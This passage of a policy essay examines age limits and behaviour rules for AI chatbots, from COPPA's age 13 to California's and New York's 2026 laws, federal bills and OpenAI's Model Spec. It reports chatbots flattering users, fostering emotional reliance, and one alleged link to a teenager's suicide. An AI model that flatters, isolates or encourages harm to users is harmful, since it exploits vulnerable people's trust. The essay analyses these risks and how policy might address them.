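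OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it on 28 April after making several changes. New users now had to give a date of birth, which blocked those under 13, and users aged 13 to 17 had to confirm they had a parent's consent. The Garante accepted this as a first step and asked for a proper age-verification system later.

Italy's data protection authority held OpenAI to the company's own minimum age of 13, though Italy's age of digital consent was 14. At first, OpenAI responded by asking users their age, as social networks had long done, and by asking teenagers to confirm that they had parental consent, which they could do without involving a parent.

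### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI announced a different method in September 2025 and began introducing it in January 2026. Its software uses signals such as the age the user gave, how long the account has existed and the times of day it is active to estimate whether the user is under 18. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies its under-18 settings. Adults misclassified as minors can restore full access by proving their age, for example with a photograph of their face.

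Even an accurate system would wrongly restrict many adults. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has 90 million adult users and 10 million under 18, and that its software misclassifies 5% of each group. It would treat 500,000 minors as adults and 4.5 million adults as minors. Almost a third of the people under the teenage settings would be adults. If the company adjusts the software to miss fewer minors, it will restrict more adults.

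How serious a misclassification is depends on what the person loses. An adult who loses access to graphic fiction for an afternoon suffers little, but she may object strongly to sending a photograph of her face to get it back. When a minor is treated as an adult, the error matters most in the conversations that the teenage settings were meant to change.

### Written rules for the model's behaviour

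AI companies that allow teenagers to have accounts also have to decide how their systems should treat them. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, the models should put a teenager's safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers as neither small children nor adults, and be open about their own capabilities. They should also take more care with romantic role-play, body image, dangerous activities and requests for help in hiding risky behaviour.

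Social networks had nothing quite like this, because other people wrote most of what their users read. A company can write a rule about flattery for a chatbot and train the model to follow it, though training does not guarantee that it always will. The rule applies only when the company believes that the user is a minor, so a mistake about age can mean that the rule is applied to an adult or not applied to a child.

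Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2025, while families were suing it over harm to their children, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November and would be limited to two hours of it a day until then. They could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company kept its minimum account age at 13.

### California replaces a knowledge test within a year

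California's first law on the subject was SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. The law, published as the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes customer-service bots, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

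SB 243 required all operators to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and to tell users that the chatbot was artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. If operators *knew* that a user was a minor, they also had to tell the user that they were talking to an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against the chatbot telling the user to engage in sexual conduct.

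This was COPPA's actual-knowledge test with a higher age, and it gave companies the same reason not to look closely at who their users were. The duties took effect on 1 January 2026, and eight months later the legislature voted to repeal them.

Newsom signed the replacement, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers called it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that his conversations with ChatGPT led to his death by suicide. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a bill tracker's copy of the text, an operator must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. The bill defines a child as anyone under 18.

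An operator that takes the second course may not relax the strictest settings for a user unless it has "actual knowledge the user is not a child". This reverses COPPA's actual-knowledge standard, so a company that has not checked ages must keep those settings until it knows the user is an adult.

### How California will establish age

The law relies first on the phone or computer for a user's age. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, explains that under a separate California act, operating systems will collect a user's age when someone sets up an account on the device. They will then pass apps only an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Once a chatbot company receives the bracket, the act treats the company as knowing the user's age range.

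With this approach, most people avoid an age check in every app, and a parent has to set up a child's phone correctly only once. But the signal is no more accurate than the age entered on the device. A false date on a phone would mislead every app that relies on it, while one entered on a social network affects only that account. The law's own threshold is 18, but its age brackets also preserve COPPA's line at 13.

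A person using a chatbot through a web browser may send no such signal. The operator must then have reasonably determined that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law. According to Eichen and Leong, the state attorney general's proposed rules would accept an age estimate based on the user's face, an identity document, or a cryptographic method that confirms the user's age group without revealing anything else. The rules would not accept a typed birth date or a minimum age in the terms of service. A 2026 Colorado law also requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public, and the state's draft rules would accept largely the same methods.

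### What a California chatbot may not do

If an operator admits children, SB 1119 requires default settings that only a parent can change:

- the chatbot does not carry information from earlier conversations into later ones, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and 17;
- it sends no push notifications;
- a single session lasts at most one hour;
- the child spends at most two hours a day with the operator's chatbots.

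A child with no linked parent account can still use the chatbot, but the settings do not change. California therefore gives parents control over settings, whereas COPPA gives them a right to consent. The parent of a 15-year-old can lift the two-hour limit or, because the child is under 16, shut off access.

The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, and parents cannot choose to allow them. Some are plainly dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or violence. Others concern the chatbot's relationship with the child. These include expressing romantic interest in the child, claiming to be conscious or human, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and discouraging breaks. They also include excessive praise and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

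Companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will harm herself, it must notify a linked parent, unless that would put her in serious danger, or give her a direct connection to a crisis line. Large operators will need independent audits every two years, the first by January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue.

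The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of these duties begin on 1 July. Read literally, the act repeals SB 243's three duties towards known minors six months before their replacements start.

An operator can avoid nearly all of the new duties by excluding minors. It then only has to check users' ages and publish a description of the checks. Companies could avoid COPPA in a similar way, and most general-audience services did. Excluding minors costs more under the new rules because the operator has to identify them, and a typed birth date is not enough. Some companies may still find this cheaper than risk assessments, parental controls and audits. If so, California's detailed rules for teenagers would protect fewer teenagers than the legislature intended.

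### New York's twelve features

New York's law, S9051B, goes further in some respects and is much shorter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out twelve "unsafe AI companion features". A chatbot has one if it:

1. suggests that it is human or alive, or feels human emotions;
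2. implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority;
3. presents its output as a personal opinion or makes emotional appeals;
4. flatters the user;
5. raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response;
6. uses health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
7. deceives minors about being a machine without feelings;
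8. simulates companionship in other ways that the attorney general may specify;
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
10. encourages secrecy or isolation, or discourages the user from seeking help;
11. puts keeping the user engaged above its safety measures;
12. produces or facilitates sexually explicit material.

An operator may provide these features only to a user who is not a known minor and whose age it has checked by an approved method. The act defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. On its own, that definition would repeat COPPA's weakness, but because the operator must also have checked the user's age, not knowing it is no defence.

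Until the attorney general issues detailed rules, an operator can rely on a user's own statement of age only if she says she is a minor. It cannot treat a 12-year-old as an adult because she typed a birth date that makes her 19. The operator must offer more than one way of proving age, including one that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information immediately afterwards unless another law requires the operator to keep it. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

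New York does not let parents make exceptions, whereas a mother in California can let a chatbot remember her son's earlier conversations. In New York, a chatbot that helps a 16-year-old with his reading may not use what he told it last week about his dyslexia, even with his mother's permission. It also may not give its own opinion on which of his two essays is better, even if he asks.

### The federal bills

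The two leading bills in Congress take opposite approaches. The GUARD Act, sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut), would ban minors from AI companions. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

The version that the U.S. Congress published on 11 May would require AI companion users to have an account and prove that they are adults. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved this, and check again periodically. A typed birth date would not be enough on its own. The original bill would have required age checks for every AI chatbot, but the committee narrowed this part. All chatbots would still have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human,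 and none could claim to be a licensed professional. The penalty would be up to $250,000 per violation.

Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the CHATBOT Act two days before that committee vote, and it keeps COPPA's structure. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would let a child under 13 use a chatbot only through a "family account" that a parent controls. A user aged 13 to 17 would need verifiable parental consent, which the bill defines by reference to COPPA. A company would have these duties if it knew a user's age or the circumstances fairly implied it, and the bill expressly does not require age verification.

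The Senate Commerce Committee sent the CHATBOT Act to the full Senate on 5 August, along with three other children's bills (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Neither bill had become law when New York acted in October.

| | Age line | What it controls | A user of unknown age | Can a parent allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | 13 | Collection of data | Usually no duties for a general-audience service | Yes |
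| California SB 1119 | 18 | The chatbot's behaviour, its settings and use of data | Company must check, or protect everyone | Time limits, memory and notifications only |
| New York S9051B | 18 | The chatbot's behaviour | No unsafe features until the company has checked | No |
| GUARD Act (bill) | 18 | Access to AI companions | No companion until the user proves she is an adult | No |
| CHATBOT Act (bill) | 13 and 18 | Accounts and settings | Duties if the company should have known | Yes |

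The states have acted while Congress debates. Since 2025, legislators in every state but one, and in the District of Columbia, have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and on AI in fields such as healthcare, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). States are also using older consumer protection laws. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI under such laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

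### Privacy

The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote to the Commerce Committee in August 2026 about the CHATBOT Act. According to CADE's *Center for Democracy & Technology urges Senators to rethink approach* (2026), the group objected that a should-have-known test encourages companies to check everyone's age, a privacy objection that COPPA 2.0 also faces. It also noted that companies would have to close accounts they believed belonged to minors without parental consent, and that people classified wrongly would have no way to appeal.

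The state laws address part of this objection. New York's deletion rules and its alternative to identity documents limit what a company can keep, and California's device signal lets many apps avoid collecting proof of age. These measures do not help much with browsers, where a face or a document will often be the easiest proof to supply. The objection applies most strongly to the GUARD Act, since it would end the use of AI companions without an account and require repeated age checks.

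The CHATBOT Act also raises a problem of children's privacy from their own parents, because a family account would give a parent "a full record of the conversations" of a 17-year-old as well as a 7-year-old. This revives the fear that civil-liberties groups had in 1998 for teenagers who need help because of something happening at home. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* says the bill puts "parents, not Big Tech, in charge". That is a good argument for limiting a young child's use but a weak one for letting parents read everything a 17-year-old has written, and the bill could drop that power without losing its other controls. California's act is more careful, because it protects a chatbot's ability to give a child information about abuse and lets an operator withhold a warning from a parent when sending it would endanger the child.

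### Adults' speech

Adults may lawfully talk to a flattering chatbot with a made-up personality, and some want to. In New York, an adult who refuses an age check can use only chatbots without the twelve features. In California, an operator that chooses not to check ages gives every adult the children's version, including the two-hour daily limit, until it knows that they are over 18.

Supporters can reply that this is a much smaller burden than a ban, because an adult who hasn't proved her age can still use the service and loses only some of its features. The reply is strongest for features such as declarations of love or claims to be human, which she can get back by proving her age. It is weaker for rules against a chatbot stating opinions, because they restrict what it may express on any subject. A court may well examine such rules more closely than a rule about push notifications.

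### Lost benefits and vague words

Business groups object that the laws cover useful tools. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version of the New York bill, listed homework tutors, language-learning and accessibility applications, and coding assistants among the products the bill would cover. The final text exempts tools for research, technical help and efficiency, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. The law therefore appears to cover a general chatbot that also helps with homework.

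But the law does not ban such a chatbot for teenagers. A company could build one that explains fractions without flattering anyone or claiming to be a friend. The objection is stronger against the limits on memory and opinions, because a good tutor needs both, and against the GUARD Act's outright ban if courts read "AI companion" broadly. Civil-liberties and privacy groups have criticised that bill's wording as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

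In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) argues more broadly against universal age checks, time limits, rules about flattery and bans. She argues that legislators are copying measures that already failed on social media. She proposes that parents switch on a "child flag" in a device's settings, which apps with age-restricted content would have to respect. California's device signal is similar, but it is compulsory and comes with rules for what happens next. A voluntary flag protects adults' privacy better, but it does nothing for a child whose parents never turn it on.

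Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the state Assembly, responded to opposition from technology and business groups by citing Adam Raine's death, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Cases like his are strong evidence that the worst outcomes deserve a legal response, though courts have yet to decide who was responsible. They support the rules on self-harm, secrecy and isolation much more directly than the rules on flattery or opinions, which legislators base on a theory about how people become attached to chatbots.

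The vaguer rules will also be hard to apply. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that New York's wording leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot that tells a child "Well done, that's right" is giving feedback if she has solved an equation, but could be flattering her if she has not. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law the strongest of its kind in the country, but his organisation helped to write it, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

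McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to word state rules to exclude some of their main products. A law that includes general chatbots would cover far more children than one limited to apps sold as companions. Eichen and Leong expect California's definition to include some general chatbots because it is based on what a system can do, regardless of how the company markets it.

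The choice of 18 rests on no better evidence about children than the choice of 13 did. Eighteen is the ordinary age of majority, which makes it easy to justify and to fit with other laws, but the research on reasoning and self-control gives no reason to apply the same rules to an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old. New York applies the same rules to both. California makes small distinctions at 16, for memory and for a parent's power to shut off access, but otherwise treats everyone under 18 the same.

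## When to set norms for AI behaviour and what to put in them

The history of 13 gives a reason to worry about the long lists of rules that states and companies are now writing for chatbots. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Congress made an early rule for a narrow purpose, with thin evidence for the exact number.
2. Companies and governments reused the number for other purposes because that was cheap.
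3. The number outlived better evidence.
4. Companies and legislators are now making norms for AI behaviour in similar conditions.
5. They should therefore take special care over when they set those norms and what they put in them.

### What the history supports

The evidence for using 13 was thin only for some purposes, and a defender of COPPA can fairly blame whoever later used that age to decide who was ready for a social network. This makes the case more relevant to AI, because the people who write an early norm rarely control who reuses it. They can, however, make sure later users can find out what it was for.

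The ease of adopting 13 explains its spread among companies better than its spread among governments. Most EU countries ended up with a higher age of digital consent, and most of those chose that age and had to defend it in parliament. But 13 was still the lowest age they could choose.

No study has identified a better minimum age than 13, so a sceptic can also ask what the "better evidence" was. The stronger evidence is about how companies applied the rule. By 2011 boyd and colleagues had shown that parents were helping their children lie about their ages, yet most services still rely on a typed birth date.

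The age-13 rule is also a skewed example, because people study it precisely because it lasted. Other early rules did not. The FTC dropped its 1978 proposal on television advertising, and the courts blocked the Child Online Protection Act. Those two cases alone would suggest that early rules are fragile. The history of 13 shows that an early rule can become fixed, but not how often that happens, so the comparison with AI needs separate evidence.

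### A phrase that spread like a number

The closest AI parallel to the minimum age of 13 is the phrase "helpful, honest, and harmless". In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic chose it as a working definition of a well-behaved assistant because the words were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what they wanted. They warned that the words were ambiguous and would sometimes conflict, for instance when a user wants help with something dangerous.

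In the group's first method, two researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations "in an ad hoc manner", about 4,600 words in all, which the model received before each real conversation. The group also shared a small set of tests based on the three words.

Later papers adopted the phrase. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used it as a "pragmatic" definition of an aligned assistant, one that acts as people want. Huang, Gao and colleagues called it "a foundational framework" in *We Need an Adaptive Interpretation of Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Principles* (2025), but complained that people overlooked how its meaning changes with the setting. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) used a separate dataset for each word: 20,000 instructions with responses for helpfulness, 30,207 questions with answers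 for harmlessness, and 817 questions for honesty, so "honest" in such an experiment means whatever those 817 questions test.

Some of the reasons behind norms for AI behaviour have been lost, as they were with the minimum age of 13. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined two popular collections of human judgements about AI answers, one of them Anthropic's harmlessness data. Neither came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the researchers analysed both using 21 principles from another project. A developer who trains a model on such data adopts other people's choices without being able to check the reasons for them.

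However, a phrase this loose doesn't constrain anyone very much, because a company can revise what it counts as harmful and keep the word. Anthropic itself has moved on from short formulas. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was giving up training its chatbot, Claude, to follow a simple list. The list's replacement is a long description of the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says this description "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Askell led both that document and the 2021 work, so the formula did not bind even the people who had coined it.

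### Habits that pass from model to model

A default could also persist without anyone choosing it, if companies train new models on text that older ones produced. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. An early habit might therefore survive in later models even after a company had filtered out every visible trace of it.

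Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged, but disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the conversation. In one test, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from a baseline of 9% to 50% when the same opening instructions appeared in training and in the test, but only to 13% when the researchers left them out of the test.

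Their experiments used fairly small models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in larger OpenAI models, but they trained them through a service whose method OpenAI does not disclose, so the question remains open for those models. On present evidence, though, hidden transfer is a weak reason to expect AI norms to become fixed. Open copying is a more ordinary risk, because a model trained on another model's answers can pick up any manner they plainly show.

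### When users and chatbots learn from each other

Users may also help to entrench a chatbot's views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a chatbot that learns from its users' opinions while they learn from it. In the model, each user treats the chatbot's view as independent evidence, though it partly reflects the user's own opinion. The user becomes more confident, the chatbot learns from that confidence, and the loop repeats.

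Whether the loop grows or dies out depends on trust. Suppose each user gives the chatbot's view a weight *a*, and the chatbot gives each user's view a weight *b*, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group fails to settle on the truth if

number of users × *a* × *b* > 1.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25 and the group reaches the truth. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4 and the group becomes confident of something false. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, which makes the low threshold less alarming. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the chatbot learns from sources other than its users.

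They then looked for traces of the loop in 837,989 conversations that people had with ChatGPT through another website. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the messages fell over time among users of GPT-4, but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. Variety also turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures of variety fell with new versions, but only two of the falls were statistically reliable. They call the evidence preliminary, and it covers the ideas people mentioned, which may differ from what they believed.

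For behavioural norms, the worry would be that users come to approve of a default because they are used to it. Someone who has talked to a flattering chatbot for two years may come to see flattery as good manners, and her approval may then help train the next version. Qiu and colleagues did not test this, but a chatbot's makers could do so by comparing how new and long-standing users rate the same answers.

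### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People object when a familiar chatbot changes. OpenAI made GPT-4o the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 public posts from the campaign to keep it.

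The campaigners had different reasons. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), researchers sorted 1,482 posts and found that 27% expressed some personal attachment. Other posters described work they had built around the model, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some people were building their own substitutes for it.

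Campaign posts cannot show how many users cared. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day by January. That figure may understate how many were attached to GPT-4o if it includes people on free accounts, who could not pick a model, but it suggests they were a small minority.

The protests kept the model available for six more months. OpenAI also responded by adjusting the personality of its next models and adding controls for warmth and enthusiasm, so a style of conversation outlasted the model that had made it popular. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and it listed less emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. Some of what users wanted back was therefore close to what the company was trying to remove.

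The history of 13 as a minimum age has no real counterpart to this kind of persistence. Nobody campaigned to keep that age, and most parents would have accepted a higher one.

### Documents that keep changing

The best evidence against hardening comes from the rules that companies write for their own models. OpenAI has repeatedly revised its Model Spec. It published the first draft with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), then put the text in the public domain with *Sharing the latest Model Spec* so that any developer could reuse it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the next four revisions, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest.

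| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | First draft |
| February 2025 | New version, free for anyone to copy |
| September 2025 | New ranking of whose instructions come first, and rules for models that act on a user's behalf |
| October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania, and a rule protecting users' ties to other people |
| December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 |
| August 2026 | Clearer rules on a chatbot's relationship with teenagers, and the removal of guidance that suited only older models |
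| October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values |

That is six revisions in two and a half years, while the FTC has finished three reviews of the COPPA Rule in a quarter of a century. OpenAI also leaves room for change. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates a small set of hard rules, which no user can override, from a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change by asking. It names revisability as one of three tests of the document's success.

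Frequent editing is weaker evidence than it looks. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and judged the two "philosophically and practically similar". The substance may have lasted because the old text was good, as he thinks it was. The document also describes only what OpenAI intends, and OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind it or teach a model something that contradicts it.

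Easy revision also has a drawback, because a company that can tighten a norm in a month can loosen it just as quickly. The *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" as one of the company's goals, and a norm adopted for that reason may weaken when the publicity fades. Parents who want a protection to last have some reason to prefer a rule that is hard to change.

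Norms seem most likely to harden when they are written into legislation, since only lawmakers or a court can take a forbidden behaviour off New York's list. Even for legislation, the record is short and mixed. California repealed its first set of chatbot duties within a year of enacting them, but companies had not yet spent years building systems around the old text, and Adam Raine's death was in the news.

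Norms for AI behaviour are being made in conditions only partly like those of 1998. A company can easily change the rules for its own chatbot. The norms that resemble the minimum age of 13 are those written into something many parties share and none can change alone, such as a statute or a dataset that hundreds of researchers train on.

### Acting early or waiting

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of how people live and work, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct later.

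The dilemma applied to the age-13 rule as well as to the technology. Congress acted early enough to influence children's websites but knew nothing about social networks. By the time researchers could describe how the rule affected families on Facebook, asking for a birth date was already standard on sign-up pages.

Montgomery, who led the campaign for COPPA, makes the case for acting early. She told the Senate in 2010 that a law passed in the first years of online commerce had established "rules of the road" and stopped some of the worst data practices just as they were becoming standard. She cited a study in which more than 95% of the 100 leading children's websites had posted privacy policies that met COPPA's requirements. But she was defending her own achievement, and a posted policy can be false. The children's sites that redesigned their games to avoid collecting personal information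 are better evidence that the early rule worked on the sites it was meant for, though many children's apps later ignored it.

That success also left a number that nobody has managed to revise. Waiting has drawbacks too, as happened with the same law. In 1998 the Senate dropped its protections for teenagers. A supporter could have expected Congress to return to them once people understood the internet better, but twenty-eight years later federal law still has none. An omission can be as hard to revise as a rule, so Collingridge's dilemma gives no general reason to delay.

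Lawmakers have reason to treat norms differently according to what people already know. Almost nobody wants a chatbot to encourage a child to hurt herself, and further research is unlikely to change that, so a legislature loses little by banning it now. California's limit of two hours a day is much more like the minimum age of 13, because one hour or three would probably have been as easy to defend. Lawmakers could set such a number for a fixed period while researchers compare the alternatives.

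Users can become attached to a chatbot. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who said the earlier model had felt "like a friend of my heart" and that they had cried all morning at losing it. A company that starts with a reserved chatbot and makes it warmer later will probably hurt fewer people than one that does the reverse, but nobody learns much about warmth from a chatbot that has none. A trial with adult volunteers who know the feature may end would partly solve this problem.

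A law could also expire unless the legislature renews it, which would force a fresh decision. That would have been dangerous for children's privacy, because Congress has failed to pass a new law on it since 2011. If COPPA had needed renewal in those years, its protections might have lapsed. A duty to review is safer than an expiry date, as long as the reviewer has the power to make changes.

### Four proposals and one uncertain user

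The history of the minimum age of 13 also suggests what a norm should contain. A hypothetical case can test these suggestions. A user whose account gives an adult's birth date tells a general-purpose chatbot that she has a maths test tomorrow. She then asks it to be her boyfriend and to miss her while she is at school. She may be 14, or she may be a 23-year-old student teacher who likes romantic fiction.

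**Rule-makers should state a rule's purpose alongside it.** Hardly any of the American parents whom boyd and colleagues surveyed connected Facebook's minimum age with privacy. If the sign-up page had explained that Facebook refused younger children to avoid asking their parents for permission, fewer parents would have mistaken the limit for a safety rating.

For the chatbot, the norm might be that it does not act as a romantic partner to a user who may be a minor, because she could come to depend on it and withdraw from other people. This reason also helps to settle similar cases. Reading Juliet's lines with her for a school play is harmless, but months of affectionate good-night messages are a problem even if they contain nothing sexual.

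COPPA's sponsors stated their goals in the Congressional Record, but families saw only a box for a birth date and misread the rule. The explanation has to appear where people meet the rule, which here means in the chatbot's reply. It also needs hard examples. OpenAI notes that "be honest" is a good value but not "a complete decision procedure", and Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new Model Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers. Stating a purpose would not have changed the behaviour of companies that turned children away to save money, so this proposal does least where financial incentives are strongest.

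**Norms should address the behaviour of concern directly, not through a stand-in such as age.** Age is a rough measure of how easily someone can be harmed, and some behaviour is bad for users of any age. OpenAI's October 2025 rule on real-world ties, which covers adults too, discourages language that could isolate people or make them rely on the assistant emotionally. Under a rule like that, a chatbot should not tell a user that it is all she needs, whether she is 14 or 23.

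Protections that apply to everyone also make mistakes about age less serious, because a minor whom the software misclassifies as an adult still has them.

Two objections are fair: adults may want what is bad for them, and "isolating language" is much harder to define than "under 18". Some features still need an age threshold, because a 23-year-old can legitimately want a romantic character. The proposal reduces the number of features that depend on one.

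**Norms should not reward ignorance.** Under a test like COPPA's, the adult birth date would be decisive, and the company would do best to ignore the maths test. A better rule would take into account what the company can tell from information it already uses, and apply the cautious version where real doubt remains. California's new law and OpenAI's age-prediction system both work roughly this way.

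Adults may have to show a company a document or their face to get a feature back, and how many do so depends on how much they lose by default. If the student teacher loses one kind of role-play but still gets help with her maths, she may not bother. If she loses memory, opinions and all but two hours a day, she will probably hand over her passport. A strict default for users of uncertain age therefore leads to companies collecting more identity documents than a mild one would, and legislators who restrict more features add to the proof of age that adults hand over.

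Companies could still respond by turning away anyone who mentions homework, as most social networks did with children who gave their true age. California makes this attractive by lifting most duties from services that exclude minors. One remedy would be to keep the basic duties, such as those on self-harm, in force for any minor who gets in anyway.

**The reviewing body should be able to change the numbers in a rule.** The FTC could rewrite nearly everything in the COPPA Rule except the age. New York's attorney general can likewise add kinds of simulated companionship to the state law's list but cannot change the threshold of 18. When a user's age is uncertain, two numbers matter: the threshold, and how sure the company must be that she is over it. Nobody can set the second number well before seeing how often the age-estimation software is wrong, so a regulator is better placed than a legislature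 to set it.

The FTC probably would not have used a power to change the age, since it declined even to recommend covering teenagers. Regulators also have to worry about the legislature, as the FTC learned from its fight over television advertising. But a regulator that can change the age can at least be made to explain why it hasn't. Denmark offers a modest precedent, since it has already raised its age within the range the GDPR allows.

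Companies review their own norms, so the useful safeguard is to publish them. OpenAI argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". With a public record, the company could still decide next year to allow an AI boyfriend for a user whose age is uncertain, but parents and regulators could notice the change.

Changing a minimum age can confuse families. A fixed age at least gives people time to learn it, although most British parents do not know that the minimum is 13.
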